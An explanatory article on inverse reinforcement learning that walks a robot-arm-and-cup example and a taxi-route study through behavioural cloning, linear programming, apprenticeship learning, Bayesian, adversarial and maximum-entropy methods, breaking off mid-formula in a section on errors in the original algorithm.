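# Inverse reinforcement learning from ambiguous demonstrations and with missing reward features

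## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The inferred goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. The problem is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it.

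Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Researchers have since pursued both. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a project that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 quantities from recorded flights, then used the result to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Other groups in the survey predicted the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of pedestrians.

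### An arm, a cup, a laptop and a person

A household scene recurs in this literature. In the *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) version, a robot arm with seven joints carries a fragile ceramic coffee cup, which may slip, above a table with a laptop and other objects on it. A person is right next to the table.

The state of the scene at each moment consists of the arm's joint angles, the tilt of the cup, and the positions of the laptop and the person. The arm takes an action, such as a small turn of one joint, and the scene moves to a new state. The dynamics give the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Transitions are probabilistic because a gripper can slip and a person can shift in her chair. A policy assigns each state either a single action or a probability distribution over actions.

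The last two parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices that unfold over time, are the reward r and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it collects on average. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

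In inverse reinforcement learning, everything in this frame may be known except the reward r. Russell's 1998 formulation takes as given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its own body. The task is to find the reward that the agent is optimising. Arora and Doshi's later, more compact definition gives the learner (the algorithm) the decision process without its reward, and a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that the demonstrator (the observed agent) produced. The learner must return the reward that best explains these trajectories. The definition also assumes that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly, so it does not separately represent what the demonstrator sensed. This omission matters whenever the demonstrator knew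 something that the recorded states leave out.

### Why not simply copy the demonstrator?

One could skip the reward and train a machine to copy what the demonstrator did in each state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare the two approaches using a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Similarly, if the laptop was on the left in every demonstration of moving the cup, a copied path is useless or worse when the laptop is on the right, whereas a reward for keeping the cup away from the laptop still applies.

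Arora and Doshi, citing Russell, note that even a small change in the dynamics, such as noisier motors, can make a copied policy unusable without making the reward any less useful. The demonstrator and the robot may also have different bodies, so the best policy for one may not be the best for the other.

Another, more mundane reason is that people are bad at writing rewards down. Arora and Doshi's example is a car in traffic that should let another car merge. The car could get +1 for each action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for each that drives them apart. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge, but it leaves out keeping a safe gap to the car ahead and not cutting in on the car behind. Fixing such omissions by hand takes a lot of trial and error when several aims conflict.

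### Reward features and feature expectations

A reward function over every possible state of a seven-jointed arm is an enormous object, and a handful of demonstrations could never fill it in. Most methods therefore assume that the reward depends on a few reward features, measurable quantities written φ. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses eight for the cup: the tilt of the cup, the height of the gripper above the table, and its distances from the laptop, the person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. In the simplest form the reward is a weighted sum,

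r(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s),

where each weight θ expresses how much the demonstrator cares about one feature. Pieter Abbeel and Ng built on this form in 2004, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the expert maximises a linear combination of *known* features. The learner has to find the weights. Somebody has already chosen the list.

In a simplified example, the reward has just two features, the distance to the laptop and the distance to the person, both in units of 10 cm. Clutter on the table leaves only two routes for the cup, each lasting three steps. One passes close to the laptop and the other close to the person.

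| Path | Distance to laptop at steps 0, 1, 2 | Distance to person at steps 0, 1, 2 | Discounted totals (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop side | 5, 1, 5 | 6, 7, 6 | 9.95 and 17.16 |
| Person side | 5, 4, 5 | 6, 3, 6 | 12.65 and 13.56 |

For example, the laptop total for the laptop-side path is 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 9.95. The feature expectations μ of a policy are the averages of these totals over the trajectories it produces. A policy that always yields the laptop-side path has μ = (9.95, 17.16). If the dynamics are less reliable and one run in five ends up on the person side, μ becomes (10.49, 16.44).

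Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features φ, the value of a policy is θ·μ. Two policies with the same feature expectations μ therefore have the same value for any weights θ. The learner also cannot reward or punish anything that does not appear in φ.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Suppose the demonstrator takes the person-side path, and suppose that she chooses perfectly. Its total reward must then be at least as high as that of the alternative. With θ_L for the laptop weight and θ_P for the person weight,

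12.65 θ_L + 13.56 θ_P ≥ 9.95 θ_L + 17.16 θ_P,

which comes down to θ_L ≥ 1.33 θ_P. Her choice reveals nothing more. Weights of 2 and 1 pass the test, and so do 5 and 1, or 200 and 100. So do 0 and 0.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect. At c per step, every three-step path earns 2.71c, including one that knocks the laptop onto the floor. Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy", and mathematicians would call the problem ill-posed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to three causes. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no decision. Third, the observed behaviour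 may be optimal under two rewards that express different preferences.

Amin and Singh rightly regard changes of scale and level as superficial. Choosing between weights of (2, 1) and (200, 100) is a choice of units, like dollars or cents. A learner that assumes perfect choice cannot rule out a constant reward by observing more environments, but it can exclude one by stipulation. The difference between (2, 1) and (5, 1) is substantive because it changes the trade-off between the laptop and the person.

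Arora and Doshi recommend measuring the effect of that disagreement by regret, the value lost under the true reward when the learner acts on the reward it inferred. They argue against judging a learned reward by its numerical closeness to the true one, since rewards that differ only in scale and level lead to the same optimal policy. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. If the true weights are (2, 1), a learner that infers (1, 1) picks the laptop-side path and has a regret of 1.80. Inferring (5, 1) is numerically further off but gives zero regret, because the learner still picks the right path.

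On a rearranged table, the person-side path might gain only 2 in total distance from the laptop and give up 6 in distance from the person. Under the true weights, this path gains 4 and loses 6, so it is the worse choice. Under (5, 1), it gains 10 and loses 6, so the learner takes it and incurs a regret of 2. The ambiguity caused no regret on the table where the demonstration took place, but it does on the new one, and choosing well on new tables was the reason for inferring a reward. However, a demonstration on the rearranged table would have distinguished the two rewards.

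### A demonstrator who chooses noisily

Nobody steers a seven-jointed arm perfectly. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, a behavioural model (an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour) in which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options.

The rationality parameter is β. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the path with the highest reward approaches 1. With weights of 2 and 1, the person-side path earns 38.86 and the laptop-side path 37.06. For a given β, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference, 1.80. At β = 1 the demonstrator takes the person-side path with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.8), which is about 0.86. This probability drops to 0.71 at β = 0.5 and is above 0.999 at β = 5.

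Besides allowing for mistakes, this lets the learner test the constant reward. Under a constant reward, she takes each path half the time, and the chance of ten person-side paths in a row is 1 in 1,024; under weights of 2 and 1 with β = 1, it is about 1 in 5. Her lapses also become informative. If she takes the person-side path nine times in ten, the model fits best when β times the difference in reward equals ln 9, about 2.2, which gives the learner an equation where it previously had only an inequality.

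This is still one equation with two unknown weights. With β = 1, weights of 2 and 0.89 satisfy it, and so do 3 and 1.64. β and θ also enter the formula only as a product, so a careful demonstrator with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences. Learners commonly fix β in advance to resolve this second ambiguity.

### Five difficulties

Inferring a reward from behaviour can fail in several separate ways, and more demonstrations of the same kind do little to fix most of them.

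Several rewards can fit the same behaviour. On the first table, the demonstrator takes the person-side path whether she cares two or five times as much about the laptop as about the person. This ambiguity would remain even if she made no mistakes and her behaviour were recorded perfectly.

The demonstrator can make mistakes, such as misjudging a turn and carrying the coffee over the laptop she meant to avoid. The Boltzmann model can account for these mistakes if they are random and if those that lose more reward are rarer. But the learner interprets a habit, such as always cutting the same corner, as a preference.

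A feature is under-demonstrated when the learner's model contains it but the demonstrations provide little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a demonstrator who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and lets it pass a laptop at a different distance each time, although she does mind how close it comes. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether she was indifferent to the laptop or too occupied with the cup to control the distance. Even an attentive demonstrator would leave this feature under-demonstrated if the laptop sat at the far edge of the table in every session, because she would have no occasion to show how much room to give it.

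A feature can also be missing from the model altogether. For example, the person wants the cup to stay low over the table, but the learner has features only for the laptop, the person and the tilt, and none for height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) study this case on a real robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They point out that tracking uncertainty does not solve the problem, because a learner that only weighs its hypotheses against each other does not check whether any of them is right. They also concede that when the available features explain the person's input fairly well, their own method may mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

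Finally, the record can lack an observation that the demonstrator had. Suppose she hears the person say that he is about to reach across the table, so she takes the cup the long way round. The log has no sound, so her detour looks pointless. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in hospital data, where a clinician's decision can look poor on paper even though it was nearly the best one given what she knew at the time. This problem differs from a missing reward feature, which concerns what the demonstrator wanted rather than what she knew. Even if the model includes the distance to the person and gives it the right weight, the detour will still look like a waste of time because the log omits what she heard.

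## Standard methods for learning from demonstrations

The standard methods ignore most of these difficulties. They assume that the record is complete, and those that use reward features also assume that the list of features is complete. They differ in what they return and in how they handle the many rewards that fit one behaviour. The simplest method does not infer a reward.

### Behavioural cloning

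Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations as labelled examples, with each recorded state as an input and the action the demonstrator took there as its label. A supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The method needs no reward features, no model of the dynamics and no practice runs.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the self-driving vehicle ALVINN (1988) as one of the earliest successes of learning from demonstrations. A neural network with a single hidden layer of five units turned camera images into driving actions well enough for ALVINN to drive across North America.

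The method assumes that the learner will encounter states like those in the demonstrations. A cloned policy can break this assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. If the arm turns a joint slightly too far, the cup ends up somewhere the demonstrator never took it. The policy has no examples there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the cup drifts further off. ALVINN had the same problem, because a competent driver stays near the centre of the lane, and recordings of good driving therefore contain hardly any examples of getting back to it.

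In the worst case, every action after a cloned policy's first mistake is also wrong. With a 1% chance of error per step on the demonstrated states, the policy then makes an average of 0.53 wrong moves in a 10-step task, 1.97 in a 20-step task, and 37 in a 100-step task. For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the average is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If the policy stayed in familiar states after each mistake, the average would be εT, or 1 wrong move over 100 steps. Real tasks are often more forgiving than the worst case because the policy may return to familiar states.

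One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the demonstrator say what she would have done in the states the policy reached, and adds her answers to the training data. This works only if she is available during training.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

The first method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's entire policy, and that this policy is optimal. It starts by describing every reward under which the policy would be optimal.

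Let r be a list with one reward per state, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state is a₁. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state. The value V of her policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V = r + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal if a₁ always leads to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The immediate reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison, which leaves P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives the constraints:

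(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

There is one inequality for each state and each alternative action. For example, suppose the cup can only be far from the laptop (F) or near it (N), and the demonstrator always moves to F or stays there. The inequalities then reduce to r(F) ≥ r(N), which constant rewards still satisfy.

To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. They wanted a large gap between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one, and they wanted small rewards, ideally zero in most states. The program therefore maximises

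Σ_s min_{a≠a₁} [P_{a₁}(s) − P_a(s)](I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹r − λ Σ_s |r(s)|,

subject to the inequalities above and to a limit r_max on the size of each reward. Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. Standard software solves problems of this kind quickly. With r_max = 1, the two-state example gives r(F) = 1 and r(N) = −1 if λ is below 2, and zero everywhere if λ is above 2. Nothing in the demonstration determines λ.

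The preference for a wide gap does not come from the demonstration either, since perfect choices do not show how strongly she prefers F. The program can also fail when the demonstrator makes mistakes. If she moves from N to F but also mistakenly moves from F to N, the inequalities require r(F) = r(N), so only constant rewards remain.

### Apprenticeship learning

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has the more modest aim of finding a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under her reward, whatever that reward is. This is possible without identifying the reward.

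Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ(π) those of the learner's policy π. If the true reward is θ·φ, the values of the two policies are θ·μ_E and θ·μ(π). The true reward lost by following π instead of the demonstrator is then

θ·μ_E − θ·μ(π) = θ·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product x·y never exceeds the length of x times the length of y. The learner does not know θ, but it can make the second factor small. If θ has length at most 1 and the feature expectations match to within ε, the loss is at most ε. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give a variant in which the loss is at most the largest weight times the sum of the absolute mismatches.

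Suppose the demonstrator always takes the person-side path, with μ_E = (12.65, 13.56), while the learner's arm ends up on the laptop side in one run out of five. The learner's feature expectations are (12.11, 14.28), a mismatch of 0.90. With true weights of 2 and 1, the bound is 2.24 × 0.90 = 2.01, and the actual loss is 0.36. The bound is loose because it must hold for every θ of that length, including those that point in the direction of the mismatch. With weights of 3 and −4, which would mean she likes the cup close to the person, the loss and the bound are both 4.50.

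The guarantee holds even if the demonstrator is not optimal, but it requires her reward to be linear in the known features. It fails if her reward also depends on anything else.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is at most ε, stop.
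4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for these weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 finds a candidate reward under which the demonstrator did better than all the policies so far, and step 4 finds the best policy for that reward. When the algorithm stops, no reward weights make the demonstrator better than every policy in the collection by more than ε, so some mixture of the policies has feature expectations within ε of hers. To follow a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of each run and uses it throughout. Alternatively, the designer can look through the policies and choose one.

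The paper proves that the number of rounds depends on the number of features k, the discount factor and ε, but not on the number of states. The number of demonstrations that is enough to estimate μ_E doesn't depend on the number of states either. It is (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ) for a failure probability of δ. For eight features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 37,000 demonstrations.

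In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid in which 30% of moves failed. They divided the grid into 64 regions, with one feature for each, and rewarded only a few of them. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A method that copied the demonstrator's action in states she had visited and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. The test favored feature matching because the true reward was exactly linear in the 64 features and the rival methods were crude.

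They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five recognisably. In one style, the driver swerved back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane. In another, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. Both styles scored 0.06 on the collision feature, but the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first and 0.009 for the second. This difference is encouraging, although the guarantee does not cover the weights and the researchers had picked each policy by inspection. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so they could not measure regret.

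A learner that matches a demonstrator also matches her shortcomings. Arora and Doshi describe a variant by Syed and Schapire, a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights. If the designer knows the sign of every weight, this learner can beat a poor demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator wobbles so much that her totals are only 9.50 for the laptop and 13.00 for the person. A learner that takes the person-side path 59% of the time and the laptop-side path otherwise beats her by about 2.04, for any non-negative weights that add up to 1.

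### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Both the linear program and apprenticeship learning work with one guess at the reward at a time. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping a probability distribution over all candidate rewards instead. One of their examples is a demonstrator who keeps returning to a state from which she lands at random in one of three states. She may value any of the three, which a single reward estimate would not show.

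The method starts with a prior P(r), which expresses how plausible each reward is before any demonstration. It assumes that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout and chooses each action by the Boltzmann model. Under this model, an action is more likely when it has a higher Q*(s, a; r), the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

To update the distribution, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of every recorded action under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A mistake by the demonstrator lowers the probability of the true reward without ruling it out.

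The prior can encode knowledge about the reward. For example, if most states probably do not matter, it can favour rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with one such prior, and a fully known optimal policy, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's linear program returns. The linear program thus amounts to choosing a prior and keeping only the peak of the resulting distribution.

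Given a distribution over rewards, a robot still has to choose one policy. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so a policy's average value over the distribution equals its value under the average reward. The policy with the lowest expected regret is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir estimate this average using a random walk that spends more time in the more probable regions of the reward space. Each step may require solving the decision problem again, so they start from the previous optimal policy.

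They compared the method with Ng and Russell's on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones, and its policies lost less value. This is a fair test of robustness to mistakes, but the result is not surprising because the older method assumes the demonstrator makes none.

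### Adversarial imitation

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) dispenses with the list of features. It compares how often the demonstrator and the learner take each action in each state, with later steps discounted as usual. Writing ρ(s, a) for this frequency, the value of a policy is

Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

for any reward r on states and actions. Two policies with the same frequencies have the same value under every such reward, linear or not. In effect, this is feature matching with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, an extreme case that Abbeel and Ng had already mentioned.

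It is impossible to tabulate these frequencies for a seven-jointed arm, so Ho and Ermon train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. It outputs the probability D that a pair came from the learner. The learner's policy receives a reward of −ln D, which is higher for pairs that look more like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

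Suppose the demonstrator always takes the person-side path and the learner currently takes each path half the time. All pairs on the laptop side come from the learner, so D = 1 there and the reward is 0. On the person side, there is one pair from the learner for every two from the demonstrator, so D = 1/3 and the reward is 1.10. This pushes the learner towards the person side. Once the learner's frequencies match the demonstrator's, D is 1/2 for every pair that occurs, so all these pairs get the same reward.

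The learner trains on states that its own policy reaches, so it practices recovering from its mistakes, which cloning does not allow. This requires many practice runs in the real environment or a simulator. The method is also limited to what the demonstrations contain, and a small number of them gives poor estimates of rare situations.

### Two rewards and a new table

On the table with the two routes, the person-side path earns 2.70θ_L − 3.60θ_P more reward than the laptop-side path. This difference is 1.80 both when θ_L = 6 and θ_P = 4 and when θ_L = 2 and θ_P = 1. The two rewards therefore fit the demonstrator's choice equally well, whether she chooses perfectly or noisily.

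On a second table, the person-side path gains 4 in total distance from the laptop and loses 7 in total distance from the person. It is better by 1 if the laptop and person weights are 2 and 1, but worse by 4 if they are 6 and 4. The methods give the following results after a demonstration on the first table only.

| Method | Result from the first table | Choice on the second table | Regret if the true weights are (2, 1) | Regret if they are (6, 4) |
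|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Person-side policy | No sound basis | – | – |
| Linear program | Weights (1, −1) | Person side | 0 | 4 |
| Apprenticeship learning | Person-side policy; leftover weights (0.6, −0.8) | Person side, if it reuses the weights | 0 | 4 |
| Bayesian, even prior | Half the probability on each reward | Laptop side | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial imitation | Person-side policy | No sound basis | – | – |

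With feature weights limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the linear program returns a reward that favors keeping the cup close to the person. This reward separates the two paths by 6.30, more than any other within the limits. Adding a penalty of λ = 3 on the size of the weights makes the result worse, because it removes the laptop from the reward and leaves only the attraction to the person. If the designer rules out negative weights, the program without a penalty returns (1, 0), which gives the person no weight.

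When apprenticeship learning starts from the laptop-side path, it also learns a negative weight for the person. On the first table, the resulting policy matches the demonstrator exactly and has zero regret under both rewards, but the method's guarantee does not cover using the weights elsewhere.

The Bayesian learner starts and ends with equal probabilities, and more demonstrations on the first table would not change them. Its average reward has weights of 4 and 2.5, which favour the laptop side on the second table by 1.5. This choice has an expected regret of 0.5, compared with 2 for the other path. The learner handles the ambiguity better than the others, but the prior determines its choice. If the prior had put 90% on weights of 2 and 1, the learner would have taken the person side.

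Without a demonstration on the second table, a method needs some rule for breaking the tie. Maximum entropy is another such rule, which matches the observed feature expectations and adds as few other assumptions as possible.

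## Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, but very different behaviours can match them. Suppose a driver can get to work by four routes of equal length, two with a toll road and two without. The only reward feature φ counts toll roads, and she uses one in 20% of her trips. A learner matches this average if it always takes the same toll route in 20% of its trips and the same free route in the other 80%. It also matches the average if it spreads its trips over all four routes, as long as the two toll routes together make up 20% of them.

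Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no rule for choosing among these distributions, and the policies it collects depend on the initial policy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution with the highest entropy, applying a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had published in 1957.

### The least committed distribution

The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories τ is

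H(P) = −Σ_τ P(τ) ln P(τ).

The entropy is 0 if one trajectory is certain. With n possible trajectories, it is highest, at ln n, when all of them are equally likely. The table gives three distributions that match the driver's average.

| Toll route 1 | Toll route 2 | Free route 1 | Free route 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 1.19 |

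No matching distribution has higher entropy than the last one. Taking all four routes equally often would raise the entropy to 1.39, but then half the trips would use a toll road.

The argument for the last row is that the other two favour some routes over others without any basis in the features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a more formal justification, in which an adversary picks the driver's true distribution from all those that match the average. The learner's loss on each trip is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the route she took. With the last row, the average loss is 1.19 per trip whatever the adversary picks. With the middle row, it is 2.44 if she takes toll route 1 in 20% of trips and free route 2 in the rest. This is a good reason to use maximum entropy for predicting routes on the roads where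 the record comes from, but it has no bearing on what the driver wants.

With only four routes, the learner could count how often she takes each one. But a city has far more routes than any record has trips, so the learner has to work from the averages of a few features.

### From matched averages to a formula

Let φ(τ) be the feature totals along trajectory τ, and μ_E the demonstrator's feature expectations. The learner has to maximise H(P) subject to

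Σ_τ P(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E and Σ_τ P(τ) = 1.

The standard technique is to give each constraint a multiplier and add it to the objective. With multipliers θ for the features and λ for the total probability, this gives

L = −Σ_τ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ·(Σ_τ P(τ)φ(τ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ_τ P(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + λ = 0, so P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) × exp(λ − 1).

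The last factor is the same for every trajectory and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as 1/Z(θ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(τ)) over all trajectories.

The multipliers θ now act as reward weights. Trajectories with the same total θ·φ(τ) are equally likely, and each extra unit of that total multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. This is the Boltzmann model with whole trajectories as the options and β = 1. Earlier, the formula was an assumption about how people make mistakes, but here it follows from matching the averages and maximising entropy.

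If a driver takes a toll route on 20% of trips and an otherwise equal free route on the other 80%, then e^θ = 0.2/0.8, so the toll road's weight θ is ln 0.25, or about −1.39. The four-route example gives the same weight because each toll route there is a quarter as likely as each free one.

### Fitting the weights

With many features and routes, there is no such shortcut, and the learner has to search for θ. It can do this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The average log probability of the record is

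ℓ(θ) = θ·μ_E − ln Z(θ),

and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇ℓ(θ) = μ_E − Σ_τ P(τ)φ(τ).

This gradient is the observed feature expectations minus the predicted ones. It is zero at the peak, so the two match, as the entropy problem required. Maximising likelihood under the exponential formula therefore gives the same answer as maximising entropy under the constraints. The function ℓ also has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

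In the toll example, the search can start at θ = 0, where the formula predicts toll roads in 50% of trips. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Adding it to θ gives θ = −0.3 and a prediction of 43%, and the next step gives θ = −0.53 and a prediction of 37%. The steps shrink as θ approaches −1.39, where the prediction is 20%.

If the driver never uses a toll road, θ keeps falling because no finite weight predicts exactly 0%. This can happen by chance in a small sample. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire that deals with such noise. Allowing for some uncertainty in the observed averages amounts to subtracting from ℓ a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which keeps them finite.

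Once the feature expectations match, the guarantee of apprenticeship learning applies, but it now comes with a single stochastic policy.

### Summing over routes without listing them

The gradient contains a sum over every possible trajectory. A trip through 20 junctions with three exits at each has about 3.5 billion possible trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the states. The passes are easiest to follow on a road network where each turn always leads to the same place.

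The backward pass computes Z(s), the total of exp(reward) over all routes from state s to the destination. It sets Z to 1 at the destination and works back from there:

Z(s) = e^{r(s)} × (sum of Z(s′) over the states s′ that an action in s can reach).

The probability of an action in s is then its share of that sum. The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the origin and spreads it along the roads according to these action probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of being in s at each step gives D(s), the expected number of visits to s. The sum of D(s)φ(s) over all states gives the predicted feature expectations, which the learner needs to compute the gradient.

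A small example in the 2008 paper has three routes from A to B with the same reward. Route 3 leaves A by its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a road to a junction and split there. If all rewards are zero, the backward pass gives 2 at the junction and 1 on route 3, so the total at A is 3. The forward pass sends two thirds of the probability to the junction, where it divides equally between routes 1 and 2, so each of the three routes has probability one third.

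Models that normalise action by action assign different probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, for example, compares actions by the value of the best continuation after each one. Both roads out of A lead to equally good routes, so each road gets probability 1/2. Route 3 therefore gets 1/2, and routes 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. On the drive back, if the three routes leave B by separate roads, the same model gives each route 1/3.

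Ziebart and colleagues object that an action-by-action model can make the best route less likely than a worse one. Suppose route 1 has a reward 0.2 higher than each of the other two routes. The action-by-action model gives route 1 a probability of 30% and route 3 a probability of 45%, whereas the whole-trajectory model gives route 1 a probability of 38% and the other two 31% each.

This objection is strong if drivers compare whole routes before they set off, but weaker if they decide at each fork. Oddly, the toll weight learned by the whole-trajectory model also depends on how many free routes are on the map. Suppose the map gains a second free route that differs from the first by one block. If a driver still pays the toll on 20% of trips, the toll weight that fits her behavior changes from −1.39 to ln(0.2/0.4), about −0.69, even though she feels the same about tolls.

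### The taxi-route experiment

Ziebart and colleagues built the method to model drivers. They collected 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They split the data into about 13,000 trips, dropped about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the other 7,403. The states were the more than 300,000 segments of the road network, and 22 features described each route by its turns and by its miles of each road type, speed and number of lanes. They believed it was the largest inverse reinforcement learning problem tackled by then.

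Each method predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The simplest baseline used road speeds to pick the fastest route. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, looks for costs that give the demonstrated route a lower total cost than every alternative by a margin. The third baseline was the action-by-action model, which the researchers tested using both its most likely route and the lowest-cost route under its learned costs.

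| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of real routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

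Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant, but its lead over the best rival was only about one percentage point of distance. The gap in log probability looks larger, with the typical real route about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers trained their model on a limited set of reasonably good routes, which divided the probability among fewer routes.

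A distribution over whole routes can also help predict a driver's destination. For each possible destination, the learner estimates how probable the trip so far would be if the driver were going there, multiplies that by how common the destination is, and compares the results. A cab heading west, for example, is unlikely to be going to the east side of town. The experiment tested only prediction and could not show whether the learned reward matched the drivers' true reward, which nobody knew.

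### Errors in the original algorithm

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published passes only approximate the feature expectations, which Ziebart confirmed to them. The problem is clearest when actions have random outcomes. The formula then becomes

P(τ) ∝ q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)),

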